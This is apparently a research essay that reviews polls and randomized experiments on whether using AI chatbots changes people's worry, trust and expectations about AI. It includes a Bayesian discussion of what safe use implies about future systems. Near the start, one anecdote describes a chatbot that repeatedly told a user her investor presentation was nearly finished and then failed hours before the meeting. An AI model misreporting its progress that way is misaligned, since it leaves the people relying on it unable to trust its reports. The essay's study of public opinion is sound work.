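Evidence on how users react to AI failures is mixed. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who saw more errors used the AI less. But in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), even serious errors made no significant difference to use among people who felt that AI had given them more control over their lives. One participant's chatbot repeatedly told her that a presentation for investors was nearly finished,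 then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself, but she did not consider giving up the chatbot. Perhaps one failure counted for little against a long run of help. That would fit the recency account only if the help soon resumed.

Public accidents may have more influence than private ones. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) cites a study that found self-driving taxis had substantially fewer accidents than human drivers, and no deaths. About a week after the study came out, a robotaxi in San Francisco trapped a pedestrian, and about a year later General Motors stopped investing in self-driving taxis. This looks like the overreaction Weber predicted, but a company made the decision, and it could have had other reasons for dropping an expensive project.

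### How much should a safe year change someone's mind?

Suppose an AI tool causes serious harm once in every 10,000 uses, and each use carries the same risk. The chance of getting through 1,000 uses without harm is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905.

Someone who uses the tool four times each working day will reach 1,000 uses in about a year, and about 90% of such people will finish the year without experiencing serious harm. Among a million of them, there would still be about 100,000 cases of serious harm. Someone who collected everyone's reports would know the risk precisely, even though most users would have no harm to report.

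A year of use without harm is strong evidence that the tool doesn't cause harm often, though only weak evidence against rare harm. If the tool caused harm in three of every 1,000 uses, only about 5% of people would get through the year without any, so a user who did has good reason to think the true rate is lower.

This reasoning assumes that the next use is like the previous ones. Hertwig and Wulff show how confident that assumption can make someone, using a rule from the mathematician Laplace. After *n* days without an eruption, the rule puts the chance that tomorrow will also be quiet at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For someone who has lived beside Vesuvius for 20 quiet years, that is more than 99.9%. The rule treats every day as having the same chance of an eruption, and ignores anything a volcanologist might know about pressure building underground. Advanced AI would have abilities that today's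 chatbots lack, and people would probably trust it with more. A thousand safe uses of a chatbot are evidence about the risk of using that chatbot for those tasks, but drawing conclusions about a different system requires a further argument.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much depends on that argument. Imagine two people who both think there is a 10% chance that future AI systems will be dangerous. Both then have a safe year with today's tools. Both also assume that if future systems are going to be harmless, a safe year now is certain. They disagree only about *L*, the chance of a safe year now if future systems are going to be dangerous. The revised probability of danger is

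(0.10 × *L*) / (0.10 × *L* + 0.90 × 1).

The first person thinks that dangerous and harmless futures both begin with safe chatbots, so she sets *L* at 0.99. Her estimate falls from 10% to 9.9%. The second person expects early trouble in half of the dangerous futures, so he sets *L* at 0.5. His estimate falls from 10% to 5.3%. If every later year is equally informative, after five safe years she will be at 9.6% and he will be at 0.3%. Both started at 10% and updated correctly on the same evidence, so the gap comes entirely from their different values of *L*.

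There are sensible reasons for either value of *L*. The first person might argue that an AI system can do catastrophic harm only if it has abilities that chatbots lack, so chatbots would behave well whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Smoking is similar. Hertwig and Wulff point out that nearly all young smokers feel fine at first, including those who will later die of lung cancer, so a smoker learns almost nothing from a healthy first few years. The second person might reply that dangerous technologies seldom go from perfect safety to catastrophe in one step, so if developers were going to lose control of powerful systems, weaker ones should already be doing damage that users would notice.

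Each position also limits how a person can consistently respond to bad news. Suppose the second person thinks early trouble would occur in 10% of harmless futures. A year with serious trouble would then raise his estimate of the chance of disaster from 10% to 36%. If he takes comfort from quiet years, he can't dismiss the bad ones as minor early problems. The first person can't consistently treat every chatbot blunder as a sign of catastrophe if she ignores safe use because she thinks chatbots are too different from future systems to be evidence about them.

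So two people can disagree about the danger of advanced AI without either having misread their own experience. They disagree about what can be inferred from today's tools about future ones, and another thousand safe uses of the same chatbot would not settle that. Evidence of how agents behave when they have long tasks, real authority and little supervision would help more, because those conditions are closer to the ones people fear. Few people see much of that behavior in ordinary use.

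## Do people who use AI more worry about it less?

Americans who use AI every day worry about it somewhat less than other Americans do, but most still worry. They differ much more from non-users in how much they trust AI's answers and whether they expect it to improve society. Public concern stayed high or grew between 2024 and 2026, even as tens of millions of Americans took up chatbots.

### Trust, worry and expectations by frequency of use

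*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presented the first results, from 37 countries, of an AI survey that Gallup is conducting with Microsoft. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

*Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, breaks down worry about AI by frequency of use. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of those who had never used it. In Canada, the figures were 54%, 72% and 69%. These figures exclude people who had never heard of AI tools, which matters little in North America but a great deal in a country like Malawi, where only 12% had heard of them.

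Worry doesn't fall steadily as use rises. In both countries, the most worried group was people who used AI but not every day. With about 1,000 people per country split into three groups, the small gaps between this group and the never-users could easily be chance. The gaps of 12 and 18 points between daily and less frequent users are less likely to be. Perhaps some never-users are indifferent to AI, while some occasional users have seen enough to be uneasy but haven't found a use for it that they value.

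Trust and expectations follow a more regular pattern. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes a November 2025 poll that asked 1,090 American adults how often they used AI in their personal lives. The table shows its results beside the American trust figures from the Gallup study.

| American adults who | Daily users | Weekly users | Less frequent users | Never-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have some or a lot of trust in AI's information (NORC) | 80% | 73% | 56% | 20% |
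| trust AI's accuracy completely or to a large degree (Antipov) | 45% | 26% | 15% | 8% |
| expect AI to make American society better over 20 years (NORC) | 66% | 50% | 30% | 19% |
| expect AI to make American society worse over 20 years (NORC) | 31% | 47% | 63% | 65% |

The two sets of trust figures look far apart mainly because Gallup counted only strong trust. Most of the trust NORC found was lukewarm, and just 5% of Americans had "a lot".

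Daily users were only six points less likely than never-users to be worried, but 34 points less likely to expect AI to make society worse. One reason may be that people can worry about something they expect to turn out well. In the NORC poll, 66% of daily users expected a better society, and in the Gallup study, 68% of daily users were worried. If both figures applied to the same group, at least a third of its members would have been both hopeful and worried. This is a rough check because the polls were months apart and measured use differently, but it fits the mixed feelings people described in Gallup's test interviews.

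Frequent users are also more likely to consider AI ordinary. Gallup's *AI*, a poll on whether Americans regard the technology as a major threat, offered two descriptions. One called AI just the latest in a long line of advances that people will learn to use to improve their lives. The other called it very different from earlier technology and a threat to humans and society. Americans split evenly, with 49% choosing each. But 71% of people who used generative AI daily chose the first description, compared with 35% of those who never used it. The question ties novelty to danger, so someone who considers AI both unprecedented and beneficial fits neither description. Even so, the 36-point gap suggests that AI seems a good deal less exceptional to daily users.

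### Does use calm people, or do calm people use AI?

None of these polls can show that using AI made anyone calmer. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that Diego-Rosell called causality "the biggest unanswered question" in the Gallup study. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but its poll asked about trust only once, so it couldn't track whether people's trust grew after they started using AI.

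There is good evidence that selection accounts for at least part of the gap. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked Americans who don't use chatbots why they don't. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, and concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Researchers at the University of South Carolina found that lack of trust was the main reason people avoided ChatGPT.

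Education and income might also explain part of the gap, since well-educated people both use AI more and trust it more. In the NORC poll, 61% of college graduates trusted AI's information, compared with 41% of people with a high school education or less. Even if every daily user were a graduate and every never-user had stopped at high school, education would account for only about 20 points of the 60-point gap in trust between them. It explains even less of the gap in expectations, because graduates were about as likely as the least educated group to think AI would make society worse (54% and 52%).

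The remaining possible explanations are that users and non-users differ in ways pollsters didn't measure, and that using AI builds trust. Researchers can separate these explanations better by randomly assigning people to use AI than by running a larger ordinary survey, which would not help much.

### More users, but no less worry

Americans have not become less worried about AI as more of them have taken it up. If use calmed people and nothing else changed, their worry would have fallen. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them every day. The pollsters changed the question's wording between the two surveys, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

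Other surveys find different levels of AI use but also show growth. According to NORC, the share of Americans who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 65% of adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the week before a May 2026 survey, up from 52% in early 2025. Oddly, this one-week figure is higher than the share who ever use chatbots in the Pew survey, probably partly because the questions were worded differently. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* also warns that estimates of use vary between surveys.

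Americans use AI heavily by world standards. Microsoft estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). The estimate was 27.5% for developed countries and 15.4% for developing ones.

Meanwhile, American opinion stayed negative or became more so. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In another poll eight months later, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*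 (2026).

Wider use of AI can come with either more trust or less. In the poll about AI as a major threat, Gallup suggested that acceptance might follow as use expanded. But its later survey with Bentley University found that Americans cooled toward AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes (Gallup, 2026). Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* also describes Americans as souring on AI even as they find more reasons to use it. In Japan, ChatGPT and Gemini each gained 15.5 points in their share of users within a year, and trust in them rose at the same time.

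### Young Americans and the "worried West"

Age differences among Americans count against the idea that using AI reduces worry about it. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Yet 48% of the younger group expect AI to harm society, compared with 35% of the older group.

Part of that difference arises because older people are more often unsure. If we leave out everyone who answered "not sure", about 52% of the under-30s and 44% of the over-65s expect harm, and the gap narrows from 13 points to eight. AI use probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. People aged 30 to 49 use chatbots about as much as the under-30s, and slightly more of them do so daily, but only 39% expect AI to harm society. Something else about being young in America in 2026 seems to matter, and work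 is a likely candidate. In a Gallup survey (2025), 78% of young adults expected AI to harm job opportunities within five years, compared with 45% of people aged 65 and over.

The pattern is not universal. In *Concern and excitement about AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries and found that older people and those who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The finding on internet use is closer to what the comparisons between users and non-users would predict. The survey asked about present feelings rather than effects over 20 years, so its results don't directly conflict with the American age figures.

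These age figures compare groups, and comparing individuals can show the opposite pattern. Young people who use AI may well worry about it less than young people who don't, even though young people as a whole worry more than older people.

Gallup found a similar reversal between countries and called it the "Paradox of the Worried West". Antipov reports that an average of 29% of people in seven rich Western countries use AI every day, compared with 17% in the other 30 countries. The same seven also rank highest for worry, from 57% in Malta to 74% in the United States. Within the United States and Canada, though, daily users are the least worried group.

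Heavy use alone can't be enough to make a country anxious. In Singapore 46% of people use AI daily, the highest share in the study, and Begeek reports that more than 80% of those who have heard of AI expect it to improve their everyday lives. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, which have little in common as users of AI. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that people already under a lot of stress may carry some of it into their feelings about AI, though the survey could not separate the two.

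### How users can be calmer while the country worries more

Worry about AI can rise across a population even while users remain less worried than non-users. Suppose, for example, that a third of adults use AI in the first year and half of all adults do two years later.

| | Adults who use AI | Users who worry | Non-users who worry | All adults who worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | one-third | 40% | 55% | 50% |
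| Third year | one-half | 48% | 60% | 54% |

The totals are averages weighted by the size of each group:

(1/3 × 40) + (2/3 × 55) = 50

(1/2 × 48) + (1/2 × 60) = 54

If worry within each group had stayed the same, the growth in use would have lowered the total to 47.5%. But worry rose in both groups, which added 6.5 points, so the total rose by four points.

That 47.5% assumes that using AI causes the gap between the groups, so that new users become as calm as existing ones. The spread of AI use reduces national worry only to the extent that it calms people. If nobody's mind changes, the national total stays at 50%, whoever takes up AI. If the new users are typical non-users, 55% of them worry, so worry among users rises from 40% to 45% and non-users stay at 55%. If only calmer non-users take up AI, and 40% of them worry, users stay at 40% and the remaining non-users go from 55% to 60%. A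 pollster could therefore see worry rise among users or among non-users when no individual had become more worried.

In the NORC polls, never-users fell from 42% to 38% of American adults between August and November 2025, while the other groups grew slightly. If each group had kept its August views, the share of adults expecting AI to make society worse would have fallen by less than one point. Instead, it rose from 51% to 54%. Pessimism fell by three points among daily users but rose by four to seven points in the other groups. Each poll had only about 1,100 respondents, and NORC treats views within the groups as unchanged, so the rise may be chance. But even if using AI makes people more hopeful, a few months of growth in use would have had little effect on the national figure, and a modest change in mood could easily hide that effect.

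News may have caused such a change in mood, because it reaches non-users and users alike, including users whose own chatbots have never done anything alarming. Gault notes that in the months before the Gallup results came out, Americans had repeatedly heard from company insiders and others that AI could end all life on Earth. They had also read a steady stream of stories about AI systems "breaking containment".

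### Which worries are lower among frequent users?

The clearest difference concerns accuracy, which people can partly check for themselves by asking about their own trade. Diego-Rosell stressed to Gault that the Gallup study measured only trust in AI's accuracy, and that people may also care whether AI is safe, is fair or protects their privacy. Someone might trust a chatbot to explain tax law but not want to give it her bank details.

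Users also tend to find chatbots useful, as one would expect of people who keep using them. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. Since about half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users felt more productive. Far fewer saw a benefit for their relationships, with 6% of all adults reporting help and 7% reporting harm.

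On job loss, however, the Annenberg data showed no clear difference in worry between employed people who use AI heavily and those who don't use it. Finding AI useful may even add to this worry. In the University of South Carolina survey, 80% of users said that AI tools made them more productive, up 20 points in a year. A paralegal who uses AI to finish a day's research by lunchtime can see that her firm may need fewer paralegals. Expecting job losses is also common outside the United States. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that, across the 37 countries surveyed, more people expect AI to cause job losses than job growth.

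Gallup (2025) defined frequent users as people who had used five or six kinds of AI-enabled product in the past week. They were more positive than other people about AI's effect on medical diagnosis and treatment, with 63% expecting it to be good, but more negative about its effect on the spread of misinformation, with 75% expecting it to be bad. People who have seen an AI tool produce a convincing false photograph in seconds have good reason to worry about how others will use it. Gallup's definition is broad and may include people who rarely open a chatbot, but the results suggest that familiarity with AI doesn't make every danger seem smaller.

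Some worries come from using AI. Among users of large language models surveyed by Rainie and Anderson, 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, 39% felt they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. These users also reported benefits, including better advice than they might have had from family or friends. Among American adults in general, 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people.

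People who use AI a lot seem about as worried about the pace of its development as people who don't, though the evidence is indirect. In Pew Research Center figures, the share who think AI is advancing too quickly is between 61% and 65% in every age group, while chatbot use ranges from 23% to 66%. If users were 20 points less likely than non-users to hold this view, and age made no other difference, the share would be about nine points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest, but the actual range across age groups is only four points. Age probably does make other differences, so only a direct comparison of users and non-users could answer the question.

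The question is hardest to answer for loss of control, because neither the NORC questions nor the published Gallup results from 37 countries address extinction or AI systems escaping human control. Gallup came closer when it asked people to choose between "just the latest" technology and a threat to "humans and society", but they could have had unemployment or fake news in mind as easily as a catastrophe. In the Bryson Gillette poll, people who knew more about AI were more concerned about extinction, although they used AI about as often as everyone else. A daily user could see today's chatbots as one more useful invention and still believe there is a one-in-five chance that people will lose control of a much stronger system.

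## What happens when researchers assign people to use AI at random?

Random assignment removes the main problem with comparing users and non-users by splitting enthusiasts and skeptics roughly evenly between the two groups. A clear difference afterwards should then come from what the researchers had people do. The few experiments of this kind suggest that brief use of a chatbot makes people more positive about AI, although in one, it also made them temporarily more worried about jobs. None of them included a question about when people expected advanced AI to arrive.

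### Half an hour with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, run in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who already had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT on three work tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. Participants first improved a rude, error-filled email about a workplace dispute, then judged how persuasive two opposing texts about universal basic income were, and finally answered questions about a difficult passage adapted from an American law school entrance test. Questions about AI, jobs and politics came straight after the tasks. The whole survey took a typical participant 28 minutes.

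| Share who agreed or thought it likely | Told not to use ChatGPT | Encouraged to use ChatGPT | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
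| AI, software or a robot will replace my job within five years | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |
| I will lose my job within five years because others are better with technology | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 |

The first four differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. For the threat to humanity, the plausible range is a fall of about 4 to 16 points. The two differences in fear of job loss could easily be due to chance. For replacement by a machine, the plausible range is from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2, so a large increase in fear is unlikely.

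Haslberger and colleagues had expected the reverse. Before collecting data, they publicly registered predictions that people who used ChatGPT would be more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI, so the results are hard to attribute to the researchers' own expectations.

Fear may have risen among people without a university degree, even though the average doesn't show it. Among them, 6% of the comparison group and 14% of the ChatGPT group expected to lose their job to someone better with technology. Among graduates, the shares were 11% and 8%. Only 213 participants had no degree, and the researchers compared several kinds of people on many questions, which makes a chance result more likely. But about four in five participants were graduates, so the overall result is weak evidence about people without degrees.

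People who used ChatGPT also gave more left-wing answers about social policy. On a five-point scale, their support for government-provided training was 0.21 points higher. Their support for a job guarantee and for unemployment benefits was 0.14 and 0.13 points higher, though these differences are less certain. They placed themselves 0.33 points further left on a scale from 0 to 10.

Haslberger and colleagues explain this by what political scientists call sociotropic concern, which means concern for society rather than for oneself. On their account, participants expected to gain from AI but realized that other people might lose, and wanted the government to help those people. This would be another example of social distance. But the explanation was not among the predictions they had registered, and participants' own words don't fit it well. In answers to an open question about how to deal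 with AI's effects on work, the ChatGPT group gave slightly less attention to job losses and retraining than the comparison group did, and slightly more to the limitations of AI. (The researchers had first removed 38 answers that a chatbot had probably written, all but one of them from the ChatGPT group.)

Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT persuaded some participants. Both groups read arguments for and against a universal basic income, but people who used ChatGPT for that task also read its assessment of the arguments, which may have been sympathetic to government support. Any resulting change in their views would be an effect of what the chatbot wrote about welfare rather than of learning what AI can do. The shift in political identity may also have occurred partly because participants tried to be consistent, since they placed themselves on the scale just after answering the policy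 questions. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia's *Rage against the machine?* (2025) was accepted by the *Journal of European Public Policy*. The abstract of the accepted version highlights support for measures such as retraining but doesn't mention the move to the left.

### Why might AI have seemed less threatening?

Half an hour with ChatGPT might make AI seem less of a threat to humanity for at least two reasons, with different effects on how near advanced AI feels. Participants may have found ChatGPT so helpful that they came to associate AI with benefits. They could then fear advanced AI less while expecting it just as soon as before, or sooner. Or they may have noticed its mistakes and concluded that AI was too limited to threaten anyone, which would make advanced AI seem further away.

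Haslberger and colleagues favor the first explanation because the vast majority of people who used ChatGPT rated it as useful. The open-ended answers about AI's limitations somewhat support the second. A question about when AI would match human experts could have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

The final experiment compared people who used ChatGPT with people who had just done three demanding tasks without being allowed to use it, though it could have helped them. Some of the difference between the groups could come from that restriction. An early test also included people who were told nothing about AI, but the researchers dropped that group because many of them used ChatGPT anyway and gave generally lower-quality answers. It is also unclear how long any of the effects lasted, because the researchers did not question the participants again.

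### Watching a chatbot do your own job

Worry about jobs did rise in an American experiment that gave people tasks from their own occupations. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 444 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and data analysts, in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Each did two writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and learned to use it, while the rest signed up for a document editor unrelated to AI.

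On the second task, the ChatGPT group took 17 minutes on average and the comparison group took 27. Professionals in the same occupations, who did not know which group each text came from, also gave the ChatGPT group higher grades. About two-thirds of the ChatGPT group reported handing in its first answer without editing it. Many participants therefore saw ChatGPT complete a task much like those they did at work, within moments and with almost no help.

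Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was more worried about AI replacing workers in their occupation, by 0.26 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, about 60% of the group would be more worried than the comparison group's average. The ChatGPT group was also more excited about automation. Noy and Zhang asked about replacement and productivity separately, so participants could report both worry and excitement.

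The abstract of Noy and Zhang's *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, in the version published in *Science*, describes the rise in concern and excitement as temporary. But two weeks after the experiment, people from the ChatGPT group were twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real jobs, and after two months they were still 1.6 times as likely.

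Habituation could explain why the feelings faded while the use continued. But the difference between the groups could also have shrunk without anyone calming down. ChatGPT was spreading quickly, and people in the comparison group were free to try it after the experiment, so they may have become more worried and excited too.

Three differences may explain why worry about jobs rose in this experiment but not in the British one. About 70% of the American participants had never used ChatGPT, whereas everyone in the British sample had an account, so the British participants may already have been surprised by what it can do. The tasks also differed, and a grant writer who watches ChatGPT write a grant application learns something about her own job, while improving a rude email shows what AI can do in general. Finally, Noy and Zhang asked about workers in the participant's occupation, while Haslberger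 and colleagues asked about the participant's own job over the next five years. People tend to see AI's effects on work as a problem for others, so they may report worry in answer to the first question that they wouldn't report in answer to the second.

### When an algorithm is the boss

People also experience AI when it makes decisions about them. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment on this that Yotam Margalit and a co-author published in the *British Journal of Political Science*. The experiment began in February 2023 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. American workers answered a survey that asked, among other things, whether they would support using algorithms instead of officials for public decisions, such as where to send police patrols and who should get food stamps or parole.

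Three days later, the workers learned which of two follow-up jobs they would get, one paying $3 and the other $1. The researchers assigned the jobs at random, but told some workers that an algorithm had judged their suitability and others that a member of staff had. Both jobs consisted of reading eight expert comments and rating their tone. The researchers also randomly assigned workers to read comments that were mostly about the benefits of AI, mostly about its risks, or about fashion. Four to seven days after that, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers about algorithms in government again, and 1,502 answered.

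Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to those answers, whether it gave workers the better job or the worse one. Yet nearly three-quarters of those in the algorithm group correctly remembered that an algorithm had assigned them. They were less satisfied with the assignment than people who thought a human had chosen it, and they put less effort into the job. Some complained that an algorithm couldn't know what they were capable of.

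Reading about AI did change their views. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read comments about AI's benefits were 12 points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who had read about its risks were 8 points less likely to support this. Even skeptics became more favorable after reading about benefits. But the effects were small overall, and the comments hardly changed opinions about using AI for parole, which most people opposed from the start.

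This experiment is weaker evidence about chatbots than about algorithms that make decisions. No algorithm had assessed anyone; workers just received a message about one, and only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT. The final survey asked whether governments should use AI, which has little to do with how soon people expect advanced AI or how dangerous they think it will be.

### Why personal experience may stay personal

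One explanation for such results comes from the political scientist Diana Mutz, who argued in 1994 that personal experiences often remain "morselized", or cut off from people's wider political judgements, unless news coverage or public figures connect the two. For example, a man who loses his job may blame his manager or bad luck. If he then hears on the news that firms across the country are laying people off, he may see his job loss as a sign of a weak economy and blame the government.

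The same could happen with AI. A woman might be pleased to see an agent finish a week of her work in an afternoon, but not ask what such a system could do to her profession in five years. Some flood victims similarly blamed the road surface and didn't think about the climate. On this view, she would need someone else, such as a journalist, a colleague or a politician, to make the connection.

The results of the field experiment fit this idea, because the comments explained AI's effects on society and having an algorithm as a boss did not. But the results also fit other explanations. People may see the connection but decide that how one employer treated them is poor evidence about what is good for the country. Or experience may influence only closely related judgements. For example, a worker whom an algorithm has turned down for a job might object to governments using algorithms for hiring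 but form no new opinion about using them for food stamps.

The British experiment may not contradict Mutz, even though half an hour of editing emails and reading texts changed people's views about a threat to humanity. Participants answered questions about AI within minutes of using ChatGPT, and the same researchers ran both parts. The American workers answered questions about parole and police patrols several days later, apparently for somebody else. The British survey itself may therefore have led participants to connect their use of ChatGPT with the threat from AI. If so, the result may show how people answer when a pleasant experience with AI is fresh in their minds and a researcher brings up the subject, which rarely happens in everyday life.

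In a newer study, *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that checked each reply in their own conversations for problems such as overconfidence, invented facts or flattery. When it found one, it highlighted the passage and explained the problem. After two weeks, nearly all the participants reported greater awareness of AI's possible harms. One had realized that chatbots were inaccurate more often than expected. But the researchers found no clear change in how participants as a group used chatbots.

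This suggests that a fairly small prompt can lead people to see an ordinary session as evidence of a wider risk, although people who have just spent two weeks testing a safety tool may feel they ought to report greater awareness. The tool covered only harms that can show up in a single conversation. It left out job losses, for instance, and gave no information about how much more capable future systems might be. It may have made people more wary of chatbots without making advanced AI seem any nearer.

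### A Danish survey from before and after ChatGPT

For *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025), researchers in Denmark asked 5,899 people whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed its risks, first in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and again in 2024. By 2024, 1,195 of them had used ChatGPT, though only 13% of those used it often. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use it, so this was not an experiment. The participants were also 65 years old on average, and about half had diabetes.

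Isaksen and colleagues conclude that using ChatGPT reduced uncertainty and mostly moved undecided people towards a positive view. Among people who had answered "don't know" in 2022, 29% of those who later used ChatGPT saw mainly benefits in 2024, compared with 14% of those who didn't. Among people who were already positive, 71% of those who used it stayed positive, compared with 52% of those who didn't.

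The totals for the two groups give a different impression.

| View of AI in healthcare | ChatGPT users, 2022 | ChatGPT users, 2024 | Non-users, 2022 | Non-users, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 61.5% | 55.7% | 35.1% | 29.3% |
| Benefits and risks are equal | 16.9% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Don't know | 18.9% | 17.2% | 42.7% | 45.1% |

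In 2024, ChatGPT users were 26 points more likely than non-users to see mainly benefits from AI in healthcare. But the gap between the same two groups was also 26 points in 2022, before any of them could have used ChatGPT, and the share who saw mainly benefits then fell by 5.8 points in both groups. The gap is a selection effect, meaning that people who were already more positive were more likely to become users. A pollster who had asked only in 2024 might have concluded that using ChatGPT made people much more positive.

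Undecided users moved towards a positive view more often, even though the gap between the groups didn't grow, possibly because people's answers vary somewhat from one survey to the next. An enthusiast who happened to answer "don't know" in 2022 would probably go back to seeing benefits in 2024, whatever happened in between. The group that later took up ChatGPT contained more enthusiasts, so more of its undecided members would return to a positive view even if ChatGPT had no effect. Isaksen and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, but had no measure of enthusiasm for technology.

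The totals don't rule out an effect from using ChatGPT, because the two groups were different from the start and might have changed differently without it. They suggest that using it made people's views more definite, since the share who were undecided fell slightly among users and rose among non-users. Some of those views may have been about risks, because concern about risks grew a little faster among users. The before-and-after figures are therefore weaker evidence than the British experiment that using AI makes people more positive about it.

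### Would stronger AI have the same effect?

Almost all of this evidence is about the chatbots of 2023. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that the British experiment took place when such tools were new and not yet deeply integrated into workplaces, and that people may worry more about their own jobs as AI gets more powerful. An agent that works alone for hours on a complicated project could impress people more than a chatbot that tidies up an email, but it could also fail in more alarming ways, for example by deleting files.

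The experiences were also brief and mostly pleasant. ChatGPT was well suited to the tasks in both the British experiment and the one by Noy and Zhang, and nothing important depended on the results. Half an hour of success is very different from a year of daily use, which also brings boredom, surprises and occasional serious failures. The British participants were also early adopters. When YouGov, the polling company that recruited them, asked 34,211 people about ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, 82% had never used it. People who avoid chatbots might react quite differently if persuaded to try one.

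Of the questions in these experiments, the one about a threat to humanity came closest to the dangers of advanced AI, but it didn't specify how likely the threat was or when it might arise. The questions about losing a job within five years did include a time frame, but someone could expect to keep their job because they think AI will progress slowly or because they think it will make them a more valuable worker.

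No published experiment seems to have assigned people to use AI agents and then asked how near advanced AI felt. Two newer projects address parts of the question. Haslberger's *How do people reason about social protection in the age of AI?* describes a plan to test 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Participants would do a task, then watch a video of about 90 seconds that presents AI as either a helpful coworker or a competitor. They would also see a video of either positive or negative expert predictions. Some people would therefore see AI as a competitor but hear positive predictions, or the reverse, which would show which video has more influence. But watching a demonstration is not quite the same as using AI, and the study would measure views about social policy.

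The other project, *Behavioral Interventions and AI Adoption Among Workers (Germany)*, is a trial registered to run from May 2026 to May 2027, alongside a similar one in the United States. It tests whether information and clear workplace rules get workers to use AI more, and how this affects their experience of it. The trial could create random differences in AI use, which earlier studies lacked. Its results would bear on how near advanced AI feels only if the researchers also asked workers when they expect advanced AI and how dangerous they think it will be.

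### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would have to give people real experience of a strong system for long enough that the novelty wears off. About half of American adults now use chatbots, so a normal comparison group without them would be hard to find. Researchers could instead recruit working adults who have never used an AI agent and give a randomly chosen half a six-month subscription to a leading one. The others would carry on as usual and get the same subscription afterwards, so that both groups had a reason to stay in the trial.

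The researchers should choose some of the tasks for participants with agents, because people who think AI is weak tend to give it only easy ones. Each month, they could set a few tasks from the participant's own occupation, including one that the agent had failed before. Both accountants would then have to try the agent on the tangled ledger. The researchers could also randomly assign participants easier or harder tasks, so that some mostly saw the agent succeed and others often saw it fail. This would show whether any effect came simply from using AI or from how well it performed.

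To test Mutz's idea, the researchers could also randomly choose half of each group to receive a short monthly article on what current AI systems suggest about future ones, with the best arguments for both fast and slow progress. The rest would get an article on something unrelated. If experience matters mainly when someone connects it to the wider question, the agent should change people's views much more when they also receive the AI article.

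Participants would give the year by which they think advanced AI is more likely than not to exist, before the trial and again after one, six and twelve months. They would separately estimate the chance that people lose control of it, and say how much they expect it to affect their own lives and how worried they feel. The later surveys should appear to come from an unrelated pollster, as in Margalit's experiment, so that participants aren't just reacting to the subject of the study. News about AI during the year would reach both groups, so it wouldn't bias the comparison.

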